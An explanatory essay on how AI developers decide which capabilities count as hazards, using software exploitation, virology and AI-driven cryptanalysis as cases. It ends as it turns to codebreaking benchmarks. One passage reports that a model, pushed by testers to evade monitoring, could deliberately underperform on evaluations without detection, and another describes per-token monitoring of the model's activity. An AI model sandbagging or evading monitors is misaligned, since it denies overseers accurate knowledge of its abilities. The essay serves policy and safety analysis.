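*Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, suggests that a model might reasonably refuse to write an attack on a flaw that became public yesterday, but help with an attack on one from years ago that most organisations should have repaired. The requests are technically the same but differ in how many systems are still vulnerable.

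Some evidence suggests that defenders benefit. According to CSIS, systems in a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After its break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The competition result also suggests a limit, since the systems found more flaws than they fixed, and patches only work once they are installed.

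Developers can make a good outcome more likely by giving defenders access first. When OpenAI prepared to release its model Astra in September 2026, it restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In the example, this kind of head start moves the outcome to a higher row of the table.

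How much a skill helps defenders should inform decisions about access, but it is a poor reason to stop calling the skill hazardous. If a company subtracted this benefit from the risk when choosing which areas to test, it might conclude that finding software flaws was beneficial on balance and stop measuring it. It would then have no way to notice if the balance changed. OpenAI's five criteria rightly leave the benefit out of the choice of areas, and CSIS rightly includes it among the things to report, since it matters for deciding what to do with the results.

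### Theorems, software flaws and virology

Proving theorems is one of the easiest skills to measure, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. But OpenAI's criterion requires test results that closely track the potential for harm, and a score in number theory or geometry doesn't. Most theorems don't provide a step that any attacker is missing. A few results could, such as one that weakened a cipher in common use. Mathematical skill might also speed up AI research enough to matter under Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Those are reasons to test AI research and attacks on ciphers directly. Treating all theorem proving as hazardous would restrict much harmless work, including proofs that a program is free of certain errors.

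Finding software flaws meets all five criteria, and the evidence is unusually direct. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. A model qualifies for that rating if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

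Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. On this test, Astra clearly outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

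These tests closely resemble the real harm, since the model attacked real software and the attacks worked. But the examples OpenAI described cover far fewer systems than the "many" in its definition, so it had to judge whether they were representative, and it took the cautious view that they were.

Irregular argues that cybersecurity techniques up to roughly the level of an undergraduate course add little risk, because anyone can find them elsewhere. Explaining a common scanning tool is an ordinary capability, while building a new attack on a hardened browser is a hazardous one. Both fall under "cybersecurity", so the threshold within an area matters at least as much as the area's name.

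Troubleshooting virology work has the worst potential outcome of the three, but the evidence is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier models outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks in biology and chemistry. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

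An odds ratio can hide the number that the marginal-risk formula needs, which is the difference between two chances. If 1 percent of people had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 4.5 percent with the model. If 30 percent had succeeded, it would mean about 67 percent. The same ratio would then describe a gain of 3.5 percentage points or 37. (Both starting figures are invented.)

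Writing a protocol is also only one step toward completing the laboratory work. In a separate trial, 153 participants did that work themselves, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. Perhaps their main obstacle was a lack of laboratory practice rather than a lack of written advice. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the models in it are now more than a year old. Neither study establishes how much current models help a trained team with a laboratory, which may need help with a failed experiment more than it needs instructions.

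The table applies the criteria to all three skills at a high level of ability.

| Criterion | Proving theorems | Finding software flaws | Troubleshooting virology work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Only through particular results | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Easy to score, but scores don't track harm | Yes, on real software | Partly; advice is easier to test than laboratory work |
| Severe | Rarely | Yes | Yes, potentially the worst of the three |
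| Net new | Depends on the result | Yes, mainly in speed, scale and cost | Likely for advice; not shown for completed work |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually neither | Often immediate | An outbreak may be impossible to reverse |
| What an attacker still lacks | Almost everything | Often little beyond access to a target | Materials, equipment and practical technique |
| Defenders' gain | Indirect | Large if repairs are quick | Real but slow, as vaccines take time |

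Software flaws and virology both belong on a list of hazards, for different reasons. Evaluators can demonstrate the dangerous act for software, but they can't safely do so for virology, so the case for listing it depends on how bad the outcome would be and how few remedies exist. A company that demanded equally direct evidence for both would act too late on virology.

### Objections to the criteria

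Many people find the criteria too vague. Many of the experts whom O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* independently said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too loose. O'Brien and colleagues warned that loose definitions could make companies report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they feared a report would fall outside legal protections. In 2025 the website AI Lab Watch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not included the details of its tests.

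Companies have a fair reason not to name the deciding tests in advance. A framework that had named ExploitBench as the deciding test would have been useless once Astra scored 100 percent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That reason applies less to words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which appear throughout OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, because how much extra risk a company will accept doesn't depend on next year's testing methods. OpenAI could say now how much a novice's chance of success would have to rise for the increase to count as meaningful.

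Vague words matter more when the company that benefits from a release also interprets them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Companies can also change their own rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

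OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that a company can reach an inconvenient conclusion about its own product. OpenAI gave the model its highest risk rating, paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of the release. It also judged for itself that its new safeguards were sufficient, and released the model two days after announcing the rating. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it rated Astra under the existing thresholds.

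In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their assessments could reveal whether a safeguard works, but the arrangement does not let outsiders decide which capabilities to track. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

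The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a different complaint about the measurability criterion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), that the framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. For example, OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risks as a Research Category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That restriction limits who may run the tests but doesn't show how much a model would help.

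OpenAI can answer that Research Categories exist for such cases, and that a threshold nobody can test would be an empty promise. Its position also has a practical advantage because, as CSIS notes, AI training tends to improve skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding, so the measurable dangers are often the ones that grow fastest. But a measurable danger can become hard to measure. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI reported that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The framework's remedy is to work around the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The same approach would suit any severe danger that is hard to test. A developer could keep tracking the danger and widen its safety margins to account for the lack of a good test.

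Finally, the "net new" criterion could let risk grow in small steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and a company reacts only to a rise of 5 points over the tools already available. If "already available" includes the previous model, the company never reacts, and after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. If the company always compares new models with the tools available in the same fixed year, it reacts at the third release.

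OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoid this problem by fixing a date. OpenAI suggests 2021 for the criterion and uses it in its High threshold for biology, and Anthropic uses the models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons. NIST and CSIS favour a comparison with whatever an attacker has now, which is more exposed to the problem. But if anyone can already download an equally capable model, a comparison with 2021 exaggerates what a company would achieve by withholding its own. A developer therefore needs the fixed date to decide whether a capability is hazardous, and a comparison with what attackers have now to decide what one more release would change.

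OpenAI allows for the second comparison in a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions rule out a race to the weakest protections, but the least careful developer can still lower the standard for others, since OpenAI's safeguards would only have to be somewhat more protective than that developer's.

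## When does skill at mathematics become skill at breaking codes?

Skill at mathematics becomes skill at breaking codes when it produces a method that defeats a cryptographic scheme people use, with computers and data an attacker could get. Few mathematical results come close. In the second half of 2026, AI models proved a famous theorem about prime numbers, weakened a proposed signature scheme and found flaws in cryptography that protects the internet. These results differ greatly in how close they are to harming anyone.

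### The hard problems behind encryption and signatures

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and the recipient share one secret key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, is symmetric. Its smallest version, AES-128, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

Strangers on the internet have no shared secret, so they use public-key cryptography. Each user keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to agree on a shared secret with its owner. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A browser checks a signature like this to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website.

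The public key is easy to compute from the private key, but as far as anyone knows, computing the private key from the public key is infeasible. In RSA, a scheme from 1977, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker would have to find those primes. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number d, and the public key is the sum of d copies of a starting point on a curve. If d has 256 binary digits, the owner can compute the public key in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling, but the best published general method for recovering d takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Lattice-based schemes use regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker gets a description of the grid that is hard to work with and has to find, for example, the grid point nearest to a given position.

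Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. The cryptographer Schneier (2026) explains in *AI's Cryptography Breakthroughs Present a Danger—and an Opportunity* that the best evidence for a scheme's security is that many clever people have tried for a long time to break it and failed. That evidence is weaker after a new kind of attacker arrives, until that attacker has also tried and failed.

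### Attack cost and how it grows

A code's strength is the number of operations that the best known attack needs, and cryptographers usually write it as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the number of operations. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would finish 2³⁸ operations in about a quarter of a second and 2⁶⁴ in seven months, but 2¹²⁸ would take roughly 780 million times the age of the universe. These figures are only a guide, because an "operation" can be one step of arithmetic or a whole trial encryption, and the count leaves out the memory and data that an attack may need.

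Cryptographers can call a scheme "broken" even when the attack on it is impractical. Schneier gives an example of a significant break that would take a computer the size of the planet a tenth of the age of the universe to carry out. Nobody could use it to read an email, but it would show that the scheme was weaker than its designers had thought.

An attack cost applies to one key size. To find out whether longer keys would help, cryptographers look at how the cost grows with the size n:

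- Polynomial growth, such as n³: doubling n multiplies the cost by 8.
- Quasi-polynomial growth, such as n^(log₂ n): doubling n multiplies the cost by 2n², which is 131,072 when n is 256.
- Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ: doubling n squares the cost.

The table compares these examples. It also includes a second quasi-polynomial attack, whose exponent is ten times as large.

| Size n | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial, exponent × 10 | Exponential |
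|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹² | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁶⁰ | 2¹⁶ |
| 64 | 2¹⁸ | 2³⁶ | 2³⁶⁰ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

Suppose a defender wants to raise the number of operations an attack needs from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸. Against the exponential attack, n has to grow from 64 to 128, which users would hardly notice. Against the first quasi-polynomial attack, it has to grow from 256 to about 2,550, which is inconvenient. Against the polynomial attack, it has to grow from 2.6 million to 7 trillion, which would make the scheme unusable.

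The computation required by the attack with the larger exponent also grows slowly, but it starts so high that the attack becomes faster than the exponential one only at about n = 1,000. Discovering it would be a real advance in theory but would not affect the security of people who use keys of size 256.

### Why the Riemann hypothesis breaks no code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof doesn't threaten RSA because it gives nobody a way to factor numbers, even though the hypothesis is about prime numbers and RSA keys contain them.

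The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely a smooth formula estimates the number of primes below a given size. Below 2¹⁰²⁴, the formula gives between 2¹⁰¹⁴ and 2¹⁰¹⁵ primes. If the hypothesis is true, that estimate is off by less than 2⁵¹⁷, a tiny fraction of the total. But to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, an attacker has to find the two specific primes whose product is used in the key, and a more accurate count of primes doesn't help with that.

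Attackers could also assume the hypothesis without waiting for a proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to work only if a more general version of the hypothesis held. People could run the test anyway. If a factoring method had depended on the hypothesis in the same way, attackers could have been using it for decades. A new technique in the proof might still lead to an attack one day, as might any deep result in number theory.

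Most famous open problems are similarly remote from practical use, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a September commentary that discussed AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Problems about computation itself are more likely to matter. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a certain family of logic puzzles takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it by showing that faster methods exist. Researchers then used the refutation to build attacks on some lattices, according to a footnote in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The attacks run on ordinary computers, and their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

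### The November attack on lattices

CIRG's main subject was four papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, with results from an internal research version of Claude. One paper describes an attack that would run on a quantum computer. The results in the other three support the security of lattice-based cryptography (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

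The attack works on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern lets a short key describe a large grid. NIST's post-quantum standards ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, both use them. The pattern makes these schemes efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why the designers didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never getting a satisfying answer.

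For a lattice with k components of size n, CIRG gives the attack's running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, the running time is quasi-polynomial, so security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. In ML-KEM, k is 2, 3 or 4, and raising it makes the exponent of the attack larger.

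CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. The simplest quasi-polynomial formula in the table gives an alarming 2⁶⁴ operations at n = 256, but the real attack has a much larger exponent. NIST intended the weakest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the older attacks need vastly fewer operations than the new one, and they are already out of reach. The new attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

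This weakness is theoretical and has no present effect, but it matters because people choose encryption standards for decades. Aaronson thinks that structured lattice problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that the hidden constants in a new algorithm "can be and very often are improved". CIRG also expects improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards, which would take very large improvements. In the simplified formula, researchers would have to reduce the exponent from more than 15 times log₂ n to about twice log₂ n before the amount of computation needed at n = 256 fell to 2¹²⁸.

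A polynomial-time attack would have been more serious. In July, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) described a method that would have solved several lattice problems in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Three other researchers refuted it about two weeks later, according to the security company Keyfactor. Anthropic's result is better supported because the company released the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

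### Seven rounds of AES

AES scrambles each 16-byte block of data by repeating a procedure called a round. AES-128 has ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer to gauge its safety margin. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a faster attack on the seven-round version, which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found almost entirely on its own.

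One stage of the best earlier attack had to try 256 values and look each one up in a large table. Mythos found a way to recognise a match that doesn't depend on the value, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. Each check takes longer, but further savings made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures it. If the running time is written as a power of two, this lowers the exponent by roughly 8 to 10.

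The attacker still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker composes and gets the victim to encrypt, all with the same secret key. A device that encrypted a billion blocks a second would need about 90,000 times the age of the universe to produce them. A faster calculation doesn't reduce the number of plaintexts needed, and the three rounds missing from the attacked version still protect the real cipher.

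The lattice attack is arguably more important than the AES attack, because it applies to complete standards that people already use. The AES attack is closer to causing harm only in that it needs no new kind of machine and its requirements, though still impossible to meet, are much smaller.

Anthropic also reported a practical attack on a weakened version of LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds required 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Mythos recovered the key from fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, so its users are still safe. But the improvement was far larger than the one on AES, and nobody could have predicted that from the ciphers' earlier records.

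### HAWK, a scheme that nobody was using

Mythos also attacked HAWK, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for one of NIST's future signature standards. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice would make the attacker's job much easier. They said their work did not affect HAWK at the time (The Hacker News, 2026), but Mythos found a symmetry that did.

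For HAWK-256, the number of operations needed for the attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. At a trillion operations per second, that shortens the attack from seven months to a quarter of a second. Anthropic published code that carries out the whole attack, so anyone can check that it recovers keys. The AES result was much harder to check, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

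HAWK-256 was a small version that the designers offered as a target for attackers. The versions meant for use were HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which Anthropic considers still impractical to attack. The computation needed for an attack still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would have removed much of it. According to Keyfactor, HAWK is no longer in the standards process. A scheme can therefore fail even if no one can break the version intended for the public.

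Schemes that have resisted attack for decades may not be secure either. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a post-quantum scheme that had withstood attacks for nearly 50 years. AI Frontiers reports that preliminary estimates put the computation needed for the attack below the minimum that NIST requires.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

The public knows least about the result closest to causing harm. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies' researchers, working separately, had discovered flaws in cryptographic schemes that internet traffic depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so programmers can't remove them by correcting their code. The companies did not name an algorithm, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public, that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected,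 and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

Two days later, the New York Times reported that the weakness concerned elliptic curves, according to the summary in Tangermann (2026), *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*. The newspaper's sources said the weakness affected a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and that exploiting it would not require a quantum computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messages, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets, but the report didn't establish how severe the weakness was or which of those uses it affected.

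These accounts are compatible, because an attack can run on an ordinary computer in principle and still need more computation than anyone can carry out. Suppose, for example, that a new method cut the exponent in the number of operations by a third. An attack on a 256-bit curve would fall from 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2⁸⁵, which a million machines, each performing a trillion operations per second, could complete in a little over a year. An attack on a 384-bit curve would fall from 2¹⁹² to 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. Schneier notes that many applications use larger keys than the ones the US National Security Agency (NSA) is worried about. He also cites evidence that the NSA knew of this type of attack a decade ago, and he believes that it isn't yet practical enough to defeat any real system.

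According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if the danger is limited to certain systems or lies a few years ahead. The companies seem to take it seriously, since they have moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and hard to explain as publicity. But they also had other reasons to hurry, including government pressure and the prospect of quantum computers, so we can't infer the cost of an attack from their haste.

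### Four questions that sort the results

A different factor limits the harm in each case. The Riemann proof contains no method of attack. The lattice and AES attacks are methods, but nobody can run them. The HAWK attack runs, but only on a small version of a scheme that nobody had adopted. If the undisclosed weaknesses turn out to be practical, users' safety will depend on how quickly they can replace what they use. These differences suggest four questions to ask about any new result: whether it provides an algorithm, whether the algorithm runs at real sizes, whether people use the target, and whether they can replace it in time.

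| Result | Is there an algorithm? | Does it run at real sizes? | Is the target in use? | Can users replace it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | No | – | – | – |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Yes | No; far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations | Yes | Probably, unless the attack improves suddenly |
| Seven rounds of AES-128 | Yes | No; 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts | Only with all ten rounds | No need at present |
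| HAWK-256 | Yes | Only at the challenge size | No | Nothing to replace |
| Undisclosed weaknesses | Not public | Not public; the companies say there is no immediate threat | Yes | Uncertain |

A large improvement to an attack doesn't necessarily bring it close to causing harm. The attack on HAWK-256 came to need 67 million times less computation, and this endangered nobody. A much smaller improvement could matter a great deal if the scheme were widely used and the computation needed to attack it were already near what a government can manage.

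The answers can also change quickly. SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, had passed NIST's early tests before researchers broke it in 2022, in an hour on an ordinary computer. Their attack used a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to codes. Until someone turned it into an algorithm 25 years later, the theorem would have looked as harmless as the Riemann proof.

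The last question depends on how long secrets have to last. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a better attack appears. A rule usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca says that users have a problem if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the scheme > years until a practical attack.

Suppose that data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 15, and a practical attack arrives in 20. The first two add up to 25 years, which is more than 20, so everything sent between the tenth and fifteenth years will become readable while it is still sensitive. The secrecy period doesn't matter for signatures, because a future attack can't let someone log in to a bank in the past. They only need to be replaced before the attack becomes practical.

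Replacing an algorithm has usually been slow. AI Frontiers cites NIST's estimate that bringing a new one into general use takes 10 to 20 years, and Schneier recalls that companies such as Microsoft needed a decade to replace a single outdated hash function, MD5. The current change is already well under way. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. If the older one uses elliptic curves and turns out to be weak, ML-KEM still protects the traffic. If someone improves the lattice attack, the older algorithm still protects it from anyone without a quantum computer. CIRG recommends such combinations for this reason.

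### Is codebreaking a form of defence?

Many cryptographers welcome these discoveries. Schneier writes that "Any new mathematics of attack also becomes a mathematics of defense", because designers learn from each attack how to build the next scheme. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust a scheme because it has withstood serious attempts to break it, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a similar case to policymakers in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), arguing that limits on finding weaknesses would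 leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

HAWK is the best recent example in their favour. Mythos found the weakness for about $100,000 while the scheme was still a proposal, so nobody had to change any software. Without that work, NIST might have made HAWK a standard, and someone else could have found the symmetry after millions of devices had come to depend on the scheme. The lattice papers also helped defenders. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that systems based on them are secure. A failed attack is only useful as evidence if people know how hard the attacker tried, so CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had attempted and how much effort they had made.

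But cryptanalysis protects people only if someone tells the defenders and they act before attackers rediscover the method. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies that discovered broken algorithms have tended to keep quiet. Even a quick response comes too late to protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Software flaws also involve a repair delay, but a company can often patch a program in days or weeks, whereas replacing an algorithm has taken years.

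Replacing a broken encryption scheme also requires a secure alternative. AI Frontiers describes a possible world that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named "Minicrypt" in 1995. In Minicrypt, symmetric encryption and signatures work, but public-key encryption is impossible, because any problem with enough structure to let strangers agree on a secret also has enough structure for an eavesdropper to solve it. Symmetric ciphers need very little structure, and designers can strengthen them by adding rounds or lengthening keys. Public-key schemes depend on a few special problems, and quantum computers would defeat two of the main ones, factoring and elliptic curves. If AI found fast algorithms for the rest, the new mathematics would explain why public-key encryption was failing but wouldn't provide a replacement. People would have to exchange keys in person or trust an intermediary that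 could read their messages.

None of the 2026 results shows that we live in Minicrypt. Unstructured lattices gained support during the year, and the best attack on structured lattices still takes far too much computation to be practical. Goldwasser and Schneier are therefore right about the discoveries made so far, especially those about proposed or weakened schemes. Schneier's claim about "any" new mathematics of attack is too strong, because it assumes that there will always be another hard problem to build on.

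### Can a model be good at mathematics and bad at codebreaking?

There are good reasons to expect skill at mathematics and skill at breaking codes to improve together. AI Frontiers argues that the training that made models good at mathematics and programming should also make them good at cryptanalysis, because it is easy to check whether an attack has recovered the key. Developers can also weaken a cipher until a model can almost break it, then raise the difficulty. Models can do a lot of sustained work in a field that has few people. The main online archive for cryptography papers received around 2,300 submissions in 2025, and AI Frontiers guesses that perhaps a few hundred researchers work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

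In the case of HAWK, little separates skill at mathematics from skill at breaking codes. After van Gent and Pulles published their work, the remaining step in an attack on HAWK was to find a symmetry of a particular lattice. This is an ordinary algebra question, and a model that could answer it for a mathematician could also answer it for an attacker. The person supervising Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

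Anthropic ran into the same boundary when it tried to restrict codebreaking. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes the company's December rules, which forbid customers to use Claude to look for new attacks on widely used cryptography or to solve the hard problems that keep it secure. Factoring is one of those problems, and number theorists study it for its own sake. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might block legitimate work in number theory and computational complexity, but expected them to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models. This suggests the overlap is small in everyday use, but most sessions have nothing to do with mathematics, so the share among number theorists could be far higher.

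There is good reason to worry that nobody can separate mathematical skill from codebreaking skill, but that doesn't make all mathematical skill equally dangerous. Schneier considers AI's progress in hacking a much greater threat to real-world security than its progress in cryptanalysis, because the mathematics is almost never the weakest part of a system. Mythos found errors in the code of several major cryptographic libraries before it attacked any algorithm, and an attacker who can exploit such an error doesn't need to break the algorithm itself.

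## How does the label change what evaluators measure?

When a developer labels a skill as a hazard, its evaluators need to know how good the model is at that skill and also what a particular attacker could do with it. They choose different tasks, put more effort into each one, and may have to guard the results. Skills without the label get ordinary benchmarks or no tests.

### From a label to safeguards

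A label such as "cyberattack" is too broad to test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, narrow it down in steps, starting with the decision that the test should inform. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official then settles three things:

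- Threat model: the attackers are insiders, developers who already work for the organisation that runs the infrastructure.
- Critical capability: the model can help them move from one computer on the network to more important ones and run malicious code there. General programming doesn't count, because these attackers can already program. Neither does gathering information about the target from outside, because they work there.
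- Threshold: the model can write code that spreads through the network in this way and that standard security products would probably miss.

If an official is worried about insiders, an evaluator can test the model on, for example, a copy of a typical company network, starting from one employee's computer. If the official is worried about outsiders, the model would also have to find a way in, and gathering information would become a critical skill. The same model could be over the threshold for insiders and under it for outsiders.

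Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold before testing begins, so that they don't argue about it once a release depends on the answer. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity only partly allows this, because it requires attacks on "many" hardened systems without giving a number. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. That was enough to trigger new safeguards, more than three weeks before OpenAI settled on the rating.

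OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and required isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. An equally large improvement in a skill with no threshold, such as translation, would not have triggered these measures.

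### One problem, two labels

A mathematical problem can be an exercise or a hazard test, depending on small changes in how an evaluator sets it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, ask models to decrypt the number 44, which someone has encrypted with RSA using the primes 11 and 17 and the public exponent 7. The private exponent d has to satisfy

7d mod (10 × 16) = 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. This gives d = 23, and the message is 44²³ mod 187, which is 22. The question is a fair test of arithmetic, and some older models failed it. GPT-4.1, for instance, calculated 44² mod 187 as 65 instead of 66.

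The question is harmless, even though it belongs to a cryptography benchmark, because it gives the model the two primes. If an evaluator removed them and used a 2,048-bit key from a real website, a correct answer would be one of the most dangerous results a test could produce.

Solving the same problem can count as an achievement or a hazard. Anthropic presented its attacks on HAWK and AES as the latest in a series of research-level results in mathematics, after several Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture. It also warned that the same abilities might soon have more practical consequences in cryptography. The problem behind the HAWK attack was to find a hidden symmetry of a lattice. The table shows how an evaluator might reasonably treat that problem under each label.

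| | Test of mathematics | Test for a codebreaking hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of lattices | A varied sample | Those behind schemes that people use or may soon adopt |
| Effort | The same for every model, so that scores are comparable | As much as a well-funded attacker might spend |
| What counts as success | A correct answer, preferably with a proof that explains it | Any method that makes it cheaper to recover the key |
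| What failure means | A lower score | Little, unless the testers tried hard |
| What follows success | Publishing the solution | Working out the attack cost and warning the scheme's designers |

People make mistakes when they use a mathematics score to assess hazards. A model that fails on a small, fixed budget may rank low in mathematics but still succeed for an attacker who spends $100,000.

### Scores on two codebreaking benchmarks

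Wang and colleagues gave the three parts of AICrypto to 17 models and to human experts. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are well out of date, but they show how much a test's format affects its result.

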